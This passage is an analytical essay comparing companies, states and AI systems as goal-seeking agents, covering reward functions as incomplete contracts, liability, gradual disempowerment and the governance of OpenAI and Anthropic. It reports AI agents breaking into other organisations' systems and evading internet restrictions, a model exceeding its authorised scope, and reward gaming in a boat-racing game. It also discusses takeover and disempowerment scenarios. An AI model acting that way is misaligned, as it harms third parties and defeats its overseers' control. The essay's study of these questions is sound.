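The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the design was bad for profit too. This is consistent with premise 3, because a company that cares only about profit can still misjudge a risk. A better objection is that companies do not pursue profit consistently. They often settle for a good enough result, and a manager who is afraid of being sued may turn down a profitable plan. Even so, profit clearly has a strong influence on them. In the years before the second crash, Boeing spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares.

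O'Reilly supports premise 4 by pointing to how companies pay their executives. Share options make executives rich when the share price rises, so the people who are supposed to restrain the company have "the same reward function as the machine". Staff may object, but their objections are often a weak restraint. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged his superiors to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but production continued.

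However, nobody was asking Pierson's colleagues to do anything they expected to kill them. If Boeing could raise its profits by ending human life, its directors, workers and shareholders would all die too, and hardly any of them would cooperate. A company made of people can therefore do great harm to strangers, or slow harm to everyone, but it would struggle to carry out a plan that its own staff knew would kill them. Lent's strongest example is ExxonMobil's conduct over climate change, where the harm is slow and falls mostly on other people. Boeing also has to deal with governments, airlines and rivals whose people think as quickly as its own. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash.

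A superintelligence might not have equals of this kind. It might act faster than anyone could respond and rewrite its own software, whereas Boeing cannot redesign its engineers' brains. The argument therefore does not show that companies are already as dangerous as people fear superintelligence would be. The comparison is not reassuring about AI either. People have survived several centuries of powerful companies, but what limited those companies may not limit a machine.

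Present AI systems are not superintelligences, but they already differ from organisations in several of these ways.

| | Firms | Governments | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | People, who can refuse or resign | People, who can refuse, resign or rebel | Software and computers |
| Speed | Hours for urgent decisions, years for large projects | Often slower, except in emergencies | Much faster than people at many tasks |
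| Copying | Can copy manuals, but must hire and train staff | Can copy laws, but must recruit officials | Exact copies, for the price of computing power |
| Coherence | Departments compete | Ministries, courts and parties pull apart | One copy has no departments, but may act inconsistently, and teams of copies can lose track of a task |
| Legal restraint | Fines, lawsuits, loss of licences, prison for managers | Constitutions, courts, elections and treaties | Mostly through the firms and people that make and use them |
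| Who sets the goal | Owners and directors | Voters, rulers and constitutions | Developers in training, then users in their instructions |

The row on copying needs some caution. In the experiments on AI organisations, copies of one model ignored each other's warnings and worked at cross purposes, so identical copies do not always cooperate perfectly.

### Reward functions as contracts

An employer cannot foresee every situation an employee will meet or watch everything he does, and an engineer who trains a robot has the same problem. Economists call the employer a principal and the employee an agent, meaning someone who acts for the principal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the employee's contract with an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores the system's behaviour in training.

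Nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what the employee earns for every action in every circumstance, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that nobody can write a complete reward function either. OpenAI once trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to circle a few targets that earned points, and it never finished the race. They argue that such mistakes are routine and have much the same causes as gaps in contracts.

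| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of a situation | The designers overlooked a side effect |
| More drafting would cost too much | More engineering would cost too much |
| A court could not check whether the employee had complied | Nobody knows how to train a system to do it |
| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designers expect to revise the rewards |

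Contracts work reasonably well despite their gaps. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and there is a vase in the way. Her contract does not mention the vase, but she walks round it. She knows that her employer might charge her for breaking it or dismiss her, that other employers might hear about it, and that she would feel guilty. Lawyers would say that her contract has an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes goes straight through the vase.

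The implied terms come from courts, customs and manners that the worker and her employer both know. This shared background makes them both willing to sign an incomplete contract. The employer trusts that the worker will be careful with things he forgot to list, and the worker trusts that no court will expect her to finish the job if he locks her out. Two strangers with no shared customs and no court would have to write everything down, which is impossible.

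Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving the robot a list of these norms is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so much on context. If the boxes hold medical supplies for people who are bleeding to death, the robot should break the vase, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult the norms around them, as the worker does.

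Knowing the norms is not enough to make an agent follow them. A company can know what the law forbids and still treat every fine as a price. The worker's knowledge protects the vase because she also cares about not breaking things, or at least about the consequences for her if she does. An AI system would need something that played the same role as that concern.

Economists also propose dealing with incomplete contracts by selling the firm to the agent, because an owner bears the losses even from mistakes that no contract mentions. The equivalent for AI would be to reward a system for the results of the whole activity it contributes to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a program that labels photographs on a social network, prompted by a case in which Google's software labelled black people as gorillas. They suggest that the program might be rewarded partly for the size of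 the network and penalised for bad publicity. This would bring its behaviour closer to the company's interests. But if O'Reilly is right about share options, it would also give the program no incentive to avoid harm that does not affect the company.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that an AI system can fail people because its objective is wrong, because they cannot see what it is doing, or because it serves some of them at the expense of others. A program that predicts crime from old arrest records may fail in all three ways. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, the people whom the police stop cannot inspect the program, and the police are the customers. Better engineering could improve the measure, but LaCroix argues that institutions would still have to decide whose complaints count.

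LaCroix also qualifies the parallel with employees. A mechanic has wishes of his own before anyone hires him, whereas an AI system, in LaCroix's view, has only the values its makers program. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had noted this difference, but they added that a system trained on the wrong reward is in effect pursuing different things from its designers. Thompson notes that even if the designers specify the reward correctly, a system may pick up an unintended goal that served it well in training. An AI system can therefore be more like the mechanic than LaCroix allows.

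Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the idea of an incomplete contract to chatbots. Developers usually estimate a chatbot's reward function from people's choices between pairs of answers. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers, a common model gives the chance that a person prefers the first as

p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a chance of about 73%. The developers fit the scores to the choices people made, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. If people tended to choose longer answers, the chatbot may learn to pad its answers. The choices also cover only a tiny part of what users will later ask.

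Stanczak and colleagues see these gaps partly as an opportunity for the public to help decide how a chatbot should behave. But while a court independent of both sides can fill a gap in an employment contract, the gaps in a chatbot's objective are at present usually filled by the developer, which is one of the parties. Public participation would make a real difference only if the developer had to accept the result.

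In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) proposes building institutions into an AI system. Parts of the system would compete for computing power under rules that made good behaviour the best option for each part, much as property rights make trade a better option than theft. But somebody would have to write those rules and decide what counts as good behaviour, and the rules could have gaps, as contracts do.

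### Who pays when an AI system does harm?

Suppose an AI system that a hospital uses for diagnosis misses a tumour, although everyone who built, approved and used the system was careful. List thinks this could leave a responsibility gap like those organisations create. People can be responsible for what a system does if they designed it, authorised its use or knowingly operated it, but their shares of responsibility may be too small for the harm.

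He proposes similar rules for companies and machines. Society should license a powerful organisation for high-stakes work only if it has procedures that make it fit to be held responsible. It should allow an autonomous AI system to do such work only if the system is itself a moral agent or someone has accepted full responsibility for what it does. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if not at fault.

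List describes two ways to build a moral machine. Programmers could write moral rules into it, which would make its behaviour easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all of morality. They could instead train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture more of human judgement but makes its behaviour harder to verify. He also supports fitting AI systems with something like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can find out what led to an accident.

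Da Silva, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects to both of List's conditions. A medical system might make fewer mistakes than doctors without ever becoming a moral agent. If doctors would misdiagnose 100 patients out of 1,000 and the system only 60, keeping it out of hospitals until it could reason about ethics would harm 40 people. Regulators can check how well it works and withdraw it if it gets worse, as they do with drugs.

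List would allow this system if someone accepted liability for it, but Da Silva thinks that would be unfair. The gap arises because no one is fully to blame, so making one person answer for everything gives them more responsibility than they deserve. If the company that developed the system pays because companies are usually liable for their products, that is ordinary corporate responsibility and AI adds nothing new. Da Silva prefers no-fault insurance, which compensates patients without deciding who was at fault.

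The charge of unfairness is weaker if one separates accountability from blame, as Pettit does. It is reasonable to make a firm that profits from a risky machine pay when the machine goes wrong, even if the firm is not to blame. Da Silva also says that strict liability usually covers much smaller harms than an AI system might cause in war. But many countries make the operators of nuclear power stations strictly liable for accidents, generally up to a limit and with compulsory insurance.

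Insurance also leaves open who pays the premiums. If developers pay according to how much harm their systems do, the scheme will work much like strict liability. If taxpayers cover everything, patients will be compensated but developers will have less reason to prevent mistakes. Da Silva's best point is that compensation and safety do not depend on the moral machine, so making it a general condition for high-stakes work would risk losing useful systems for little gain.

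### Institutions that no longer need people

List and Da Silva both assume that institutions will be there to license and insure AI systems on the public's behalf. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove much of the reason those institutions have for serving the public. In outline:

1. Economies and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy.
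2. They also serve people because they cannot work without them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. If AI systems can do this work better and more cheaply, competition will push firms and states to replace people.
4. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to make them do so.
5. People could therefore lose their influence for good, even if no AI system ever sets out to seize power.

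About 60% of America's national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of its economy. Most people can buy things because someone needs their work. If their work were no longer needed, firms might do better by supplying data centres than households. In the milder version of the forecast, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

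The argument about states is similar. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them productive. Governments funded by oil revenues need their citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues think this often makes such governments less responsive. A dictator has always needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines under his control would not refuse, and they might detect a protest before it began.

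Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to repair one institution will put more strain on another. For instance, a state could tax the profits from AI and pay everybody an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to influence AI laws.

Their case gains some support from the reason Boeing could not carry out a plan that would kill its staff. A company is restrained partly by the fact that it consists of people. If it replaced most of them with AI systems, it would lose some of that restraint, and the comparison with AI would fit it better than it fits any company today.

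But institutions also serve people for reasons other than dependence. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners who will never work again, mainly because pensioners vote and other people care about them. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples make it doubtful that a state stops serving people as soon as it stops needing their work. They offer little reassurance about a world in which the state needs nobody's work, because Norway still depends on its workers and soldiers, and working people have reason to support pensions while they have parents and expect to grow old.

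In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such forecasts depict a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He says Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes the problem worse and omit feedback that slows it down. People who expected to lose their jobs and votes would organise, possibly long before AI could replace them, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He thinks the result could be major social conflict, a reversal of the trend or different paths in different countries.

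This is a fair criticism of any confident forecast, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and other remedies and explain why they think these might fail. Much also depends on when people resist, because strikes hurt employers only while employers need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies still use human soldiers. If Jedlička is right that opposition will come early, it will come while people still have these powers.

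### A superintelligence with a reason to hold back

Thompson is more hopeful about AI that nobody controls. He assumes a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants some resource they produce, such as zinc, and asks when it would do better to leave them some of it. If people can punish theft and find it worthwhile to do so, the AI will trade. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI will take less so that they stay.

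When people have neither option, Thompson relies on Olson's argument about the settled bandit. Let S be what the AI gains in the first year if it takes everything, s what it gains in each later year once people have stopped producing much, and T what it gains each year from a moderate tax. Let δ be the value it puts on a pound next year compared with a pound today. It prefers the tax if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

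If S is £100 million, s is £20 million and T is £60 million, it prefers the tax whenever δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it could back itself up and would never have to die.

Thompson adds a case in which the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI will pay if it values the future goods enough. This assumes that it cannot force people to work or take its payment back afterwards. Thompson does consider slavery, and argues that a patient owner would keep its slaves fed, healthy and educated if that made them more productive. That would avoid extinction, but few people would call it a good outcome.

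The more serious objection is that all these arguments depend on people producing something of value to the AI, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people, its computing power might be worth more in other uses, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to them. But people need land, food and energy, and the AI might have better uses for those resources. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but it was no longer worth feeding so many of them.

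Patience could then make things worse. Suppose the AI could replace the people with machines, which would yield nothing in the first year and £200 million every year after. If δ is 0.9, the £60 million tax is worth £600 million to the AI and the machines are worth £1.8 billion. An impatient AI with a δ of 0.2 would value the tax at £75 million and the machines at only £50 million, so it would prefer the tax to replacing people.

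Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but damages their surroundings as it pursues its own goals. He suggests that people could pay it to do less damage, and that they would be willing to pay more if the damage were worse. But such an AI would have little use for payment, and if it did want something people owned, it might be strong enough to take it.

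## Can organisations be built to pursue public goals?

A company is easier to redesign than a superintelligence would be. Its founders can write a purpose into its constitution, lawmakers can change its directors' duties, and either may be able to decide who appoints the board. People who make such changes usually want the company to internalise a public goal, which means pursuing it or treating it as a limit for its own sake, and not only because of taxes and fines.

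The dye works could internalise the goal of a clean river in three ways:

- Objective: when the board compares plans, it subtracts something for dead fish, even if nobody will ever make the company pay for them.
- Limit: the board rules out any plan that involves dumping, and only then looks for the most profitable one.
- Power: people who care about the river help to run the company. The fishermen might elect two directors, or a charity might own most of the shares.

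Giving the fishermen seats on the board helps the river only if their directors change what the company aims at or refuses to do. But power on the board still matters, because a board that has adopted a goal can usually drop it.

One test of whether a company has internalised a goal is whether it still pursues the goal when doing so is costly and nobody outside is watching. Volkswagen failed this test. Software in its diesel cars detected when they were being tested in a laboratory and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

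The test is hard to apply because outsiders cannot see what a company does unobserved. They have to look for cases that came to light later, as DuPont's did, or for times when the usual pressures were weak, such as when the people in charge were about to leave.

### Letting shareholders vote

Hart and Zingales argue that managers should serve their shareholders' welfare, including their concern for other people, because shareholders often cannot undo a company's harm with their dividends. They propose letting shareholders vote on company policy to show what they want. Voting also partly answers the worry that managers would use ethics as an excuse for serving themselves, since shareholders would choose the ethical aims.

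In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compare voting with selling one's shares. If a shareholder who owns one ten-thousandth of the paper mill casts the deciding vote for the clean process, she loses £200 and everyone else together gains about £4 million. She will vote for it if she cares even one twenty-thousandth as much about other people's money as about her own. Broccardo and her colleagues conclude that voting leads to the socially best outcome if most investors care even slightly about others.

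Selling shares in protest works less well than voting. The mill is worth £12 million with the cheap process and £10 million with the clean one, so managers who want a high share price will switch only if protest sales cut the polluting mill's value by more than a sixth. Investors who don't care about the river will buy the shares long before the price falls that far. Selling does better than voting only when most investors are purely selfish, and even then it usually falls short of the best outcome.

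The result of a shareholder vote depends on who votes. Many people own shares through pension and index funds, whose managers vote on their behalf and often have a duty to protect their financial returns. Shareholders also cannot vote on what they do not know about. DuPont's shareholders had no say in 1984 because the executives had not told them about the contaminated water.

Hart and Zingales point to several votes in 2021 as signs that shareholders care about more than money. At ExxonMobil, 64% voted for a report on whether its lobbying fitted international climate goals. At Duke Energy, 52% asked the company to disclose its political contributions, and at Wendy's, 95% asked for evidence on how its suppliers protected workers. In these votes, though, as in the DuPont vote on plastic, shareholders asked only for information.

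ExxonMobil had a more consequential vote the same year. Engine No. 1, an investment fund with about 0.02% of the shares, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board after criticising the company's plans for the shift away from fossil fuels. The fund argued largely that those plans were bad for investors. ExxonMobil later bought the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion. The vote shows that shareholders can change a board, but it is poor evidence that they will accept much lower profits for the sake of the climate.

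### Duties to employees and communities

Another approach is to tell directors to look after employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. The 181 chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable's statement in 2019 promised to look after all these groups. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. In 47 of the 48 companies that replied, the board had not approved it. Chief executives normally ask their boards before making a major policy change, so they evidently did not regard the statement as one.

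That finding fits Jamie Dimon's claim that the companies already worked this way. Company sales provide a better test, because the directors who negotiate a sale often leave afterwards and so have less reason to worry about their reputation with the staff. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Tallarita studied more than 100 sales of listed companies to private equity firms, all in states whose laws allow directors to consider employees and communities when they sell. The directors negotiated gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very rarely obtained protection for anyone else.

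These laws only permit directors to consider people other than shareholders, while shareholders can reject a sale and elect the board. The economist Colin Mayer, replying to Bebchuk and Tallarita in 2021, rejects the choice between serving shareholders and serving stakeholders. He thinks a company's purpose should be to solve people's problems profitably without profiting from causing them, and he wants law and governance to hold directors to it. A study of directors under the present rules cannot show how they would behave under the rules Mayer wants, but it suggests that allowing them to be generous is not enough.

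Alex Edmans found that companies on an American list of the best employers had share returns 2.3 to 3.8 percentage points a year higher than their peers' between 1984 and 2011. Treating employees well may therefore be profitable, so it is weak evidence that a company has made their welfare one of its own goals. A company that cared only about profit would have a reason to treat them the same way.

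German law requires some companies to let their workers choose a third of the supervisory board, but it exempted new stock corporations registered after 10 August 1994. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. They found that the workers' seats had no effect on wages and, if anything, increased investment. However, the workers' representatives were a minority on the board, and workers may have wanted other things, such as safer jobs.

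### Benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires these directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose.

The law does not say how much weight each should get. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and choose something a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If the dye works were a listed benefit corporation dedicated to clean rivers, the fishermen could not enforce its purpose unless they bought enough shares. The company would have to report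 to shareholders on its progress every two years, but Delaware would not require an outsider to check the report.

Benefit corporation status mainly permits directors to weigh public goals against shareholders' interests. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a benefit corporation could have considered the forum too, though they would still have been free to accept the offer.

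Most research on benefit corporations concerns how they raise money, not whether they behave better. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that investors put more than $2.5 billion into 295 of them between 2013 and 2019, so the legal form does not deter investors. J. Haskell Murray found in 2015 that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations he examined had published the reports their states required. Founders who choose this form probably differ from other founders, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the founders.

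A French case suggests that a stated purpose gives little protection when the owners are unhappy. In June 2020, shareholders of the food company Danone voted by more than 99% to give it a legal status with social and environmental goals. Nine months later, after investment funds complained about Danone's weak returns, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change.

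### Companies owned by foundations

A foundation that owns a company can protect the company's managers from this kind of pressure. Denmark has many such foundations, including those that control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the company's capital but about 77% of the votes. The founders cannot take their money back, the board must follow the foundation's charter, and a government agency supervises the foundation.

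The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues found that foundation-owned firms in Denmark replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other firms. He and Christa Børsting found in a 2017 study that these firms also paid employees more, kept them longer and had better reputations. Some of these differences may come from the founders rather than the foundations, because people who give away their companies probably ran them differently from other owners. Survival is also a doubtful measure of public benefit, since some charters require the foundation to preserve the company.

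In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had collapsed, the foundation pushed for faster change, and the company's chair and six other directors stepped down. The foundation clearly had power over the company, and used it to deal with a commercial problem. It also gives large sums to medical research, so higher profits help it do good. Neither its power nor its giving rules out high drug prices. A foundation can remove the pressure for quick profits without giving the company a reason to sell insulin more cheaply.

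### Central banks

Governments can also design public bodies around a goal, and independent central banks are probably the best-studied example. A politician may promise low inflation but later want to let it rise briefly to increase employment before an election. If people expect this, they demand higher wages in advance, and inflation rises without increasing employment.

In a simple version of a model that Robert Barro and David Gordon published in 1983, the government scores inflation of π per cent as

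4 × (π − πᵉ) − π²/2

where πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. The first part is the gain in jobs from surprising them, and the second is the harm that inflation does. If people expect zero inflation, the government does best by choosing 4%, for a score of 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%. The government then still chooses 4%, nobody is surprised, and the score is −8. A central banker who cares only about inflation would choose zero, people would expect zero, and the score would be 0. The public does better if it hands the decision to somebody whose goal is narrower than its own.

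In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and 7.6% in New Zealand and 8.5% in Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence. Adam Posen objected that independence might not be the cause of low inflation, because a country whose banks and savers hate inflation may also choose an independent central bank.

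An organisation's mandate matters, but so does its officials' protection from political pressure, as Turkey's central bank shows. President Erdoğan dismissed three of the bank's governors between 2019 and 2021 and pressed for lower interest rates. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

Independence makes a public body less accountable to voters. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. When inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, the governor had to write public letters explaining why, but voters could not remove him. This is easier to accept because the target is a single published number, so the public can see when the bank misses it. Officials with a mandate to benefit humanity would be much harder to judge.

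### OpenAI

The AI company OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit, with the nonprofit in control.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and many of them had shares they hoped to sell. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not run the company without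 the people who wanted him back. Whether or not it was right about him, its formal control gave it much less power than it had appeared to.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. Delaware's attorney general published the terms on which she did not object, and California's reached a similar agreement. The main terms were:

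- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must not sit on the company's board.

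The second term goes further than the ordinary duty of a benefit corporation because it forbids directors to trade safety against profit. But people could still disagree about which questions concern safety. Even with two separate directors, nearly the same people could run the foundation and the company, and they would then mostly be supervising themselves.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and obtain $150 billion in damages. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, a jury took less than two hours in May 2026 to decide that he had sued too late. The judge accepted this and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The trial therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. If OpenAI breaks its 2025 terms, the attorneys general will probably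 be the ones who must act.

### Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI has a foundation with a large stake, whereas Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns one special share. The trustees elect directors but receive no money from the share, so higher profits do not make the trust richer. Like the independence of a central bank, this arrangement is meant to protect some decision-makers from the usual pressures. Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, as a trustee.

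Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the trust was entitled to elect four of the company's seven directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of those seats was vacant in early October 2026, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. The vacancy left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, so the trust had no working majority. The agreement governing the trust was not public. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

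The share sale changed the balance of control at Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, and that a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. One of the remaining seats had previously belonged to the investors who held preferred shares.

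The trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three directors and nominates a fourth, whose appointment or removal requires the agreement of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on it under an exemption from the usual stock exchange rules. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator thezvi, says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

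NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. Its directors would have to do that, and they would need the fourth director's vote if everyone else on the board opposed them. If the founders are less committed to safety than they say, the trust will be a weak check on them, at least until enough of them leave for their special share to lapse.

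| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses most, with founders' consent for one; the founders' votes decide the rest |
| Does the overseer gain from profit? | Yes, through the foundation's shares | No, the trust's share pays nothing |
| Duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance it with other interests |
| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general, under the terms of 2025 | Mainly shareholders with large enough holdings |
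| Main weakness | The same people can sit on both boards | Founders can resist the trust |

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would value Anthropic's shares less because of its public duty, and that this duty mattered more than OpenAI's foundation. The comparison is odd, because OpenAI's business is also a benefit corporation. Anthropic's filing warned buyers that the company's structure might lead to decisions that hurt its finances. Even so, the shares opened 34% above their sale price in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Perhaps investors liked the company enough to accept the risk, or did not expect it to make large sacrifices.

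### Why did both companies pause?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition gave both companies a reason to loosen limits they had set for themselves.

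Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more of its work after another agent got round its internet restrictions. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal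 safety tests* (2026).

The companies' structures do not explain the timing. Anthropic was a benefit corporation with a trust both when it dropped its promise in February and when it paused that summer. OpenAI's foundation was also in place throughout. A company also does not need such a structure to delay a model. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta, an ordinary company he controls, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust may have made the pauses longer or easier to agree on. Good evidence for this would be a case in which one of them overruled executives who wanted to continue.

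Concern for reputation fits the timing better. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had said publicly that it took unusual care. Customers also have reasons to avoid an agent that breaks into other people's systems.

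Both companies also had reason to fear regulators. Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the large AI companies since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The same month, a senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. A pause might make harsh rules less likely, or at least give a company a better answer when officials asked what it had done.

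People at both companies may still have been sincerely concerned, since they had just watched their systems do something dangerous. The shelved release and the paused training come closest to passing the test of costly and unobserved conduct, because outsiders knew little about the work at the time. But they pass only in part, because users would soon have noticed if OpenAI had released a model that exceeded its instructions, and continued training risked further break-ins that the victims might have discovered. A company that cared only about its long-term profits could therefore have made the same decisions.

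The companies have since agreed to closer outside scrutiny. In an essay in September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could record what each company does when a risk is hidden and a rival is catching up. If they can publish their findings, such conduct will become less private, so good behaviour will be weaker evidence of internalised goals but more useful to the public.

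On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." On thezvi's reading, the prospectus commits the company to much less, because it treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. Waiting may also be expensive. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, and it must pay much of its cloud bill whether or not it uses the computers. OpenAI faces similar pressure. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If Anthropic's next model fails a safety test while a rival's is selling well, Anthropic's directors will have to decide whether to keep paying for idle computers, and the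 law will let them weigh that cost against the public benefit.
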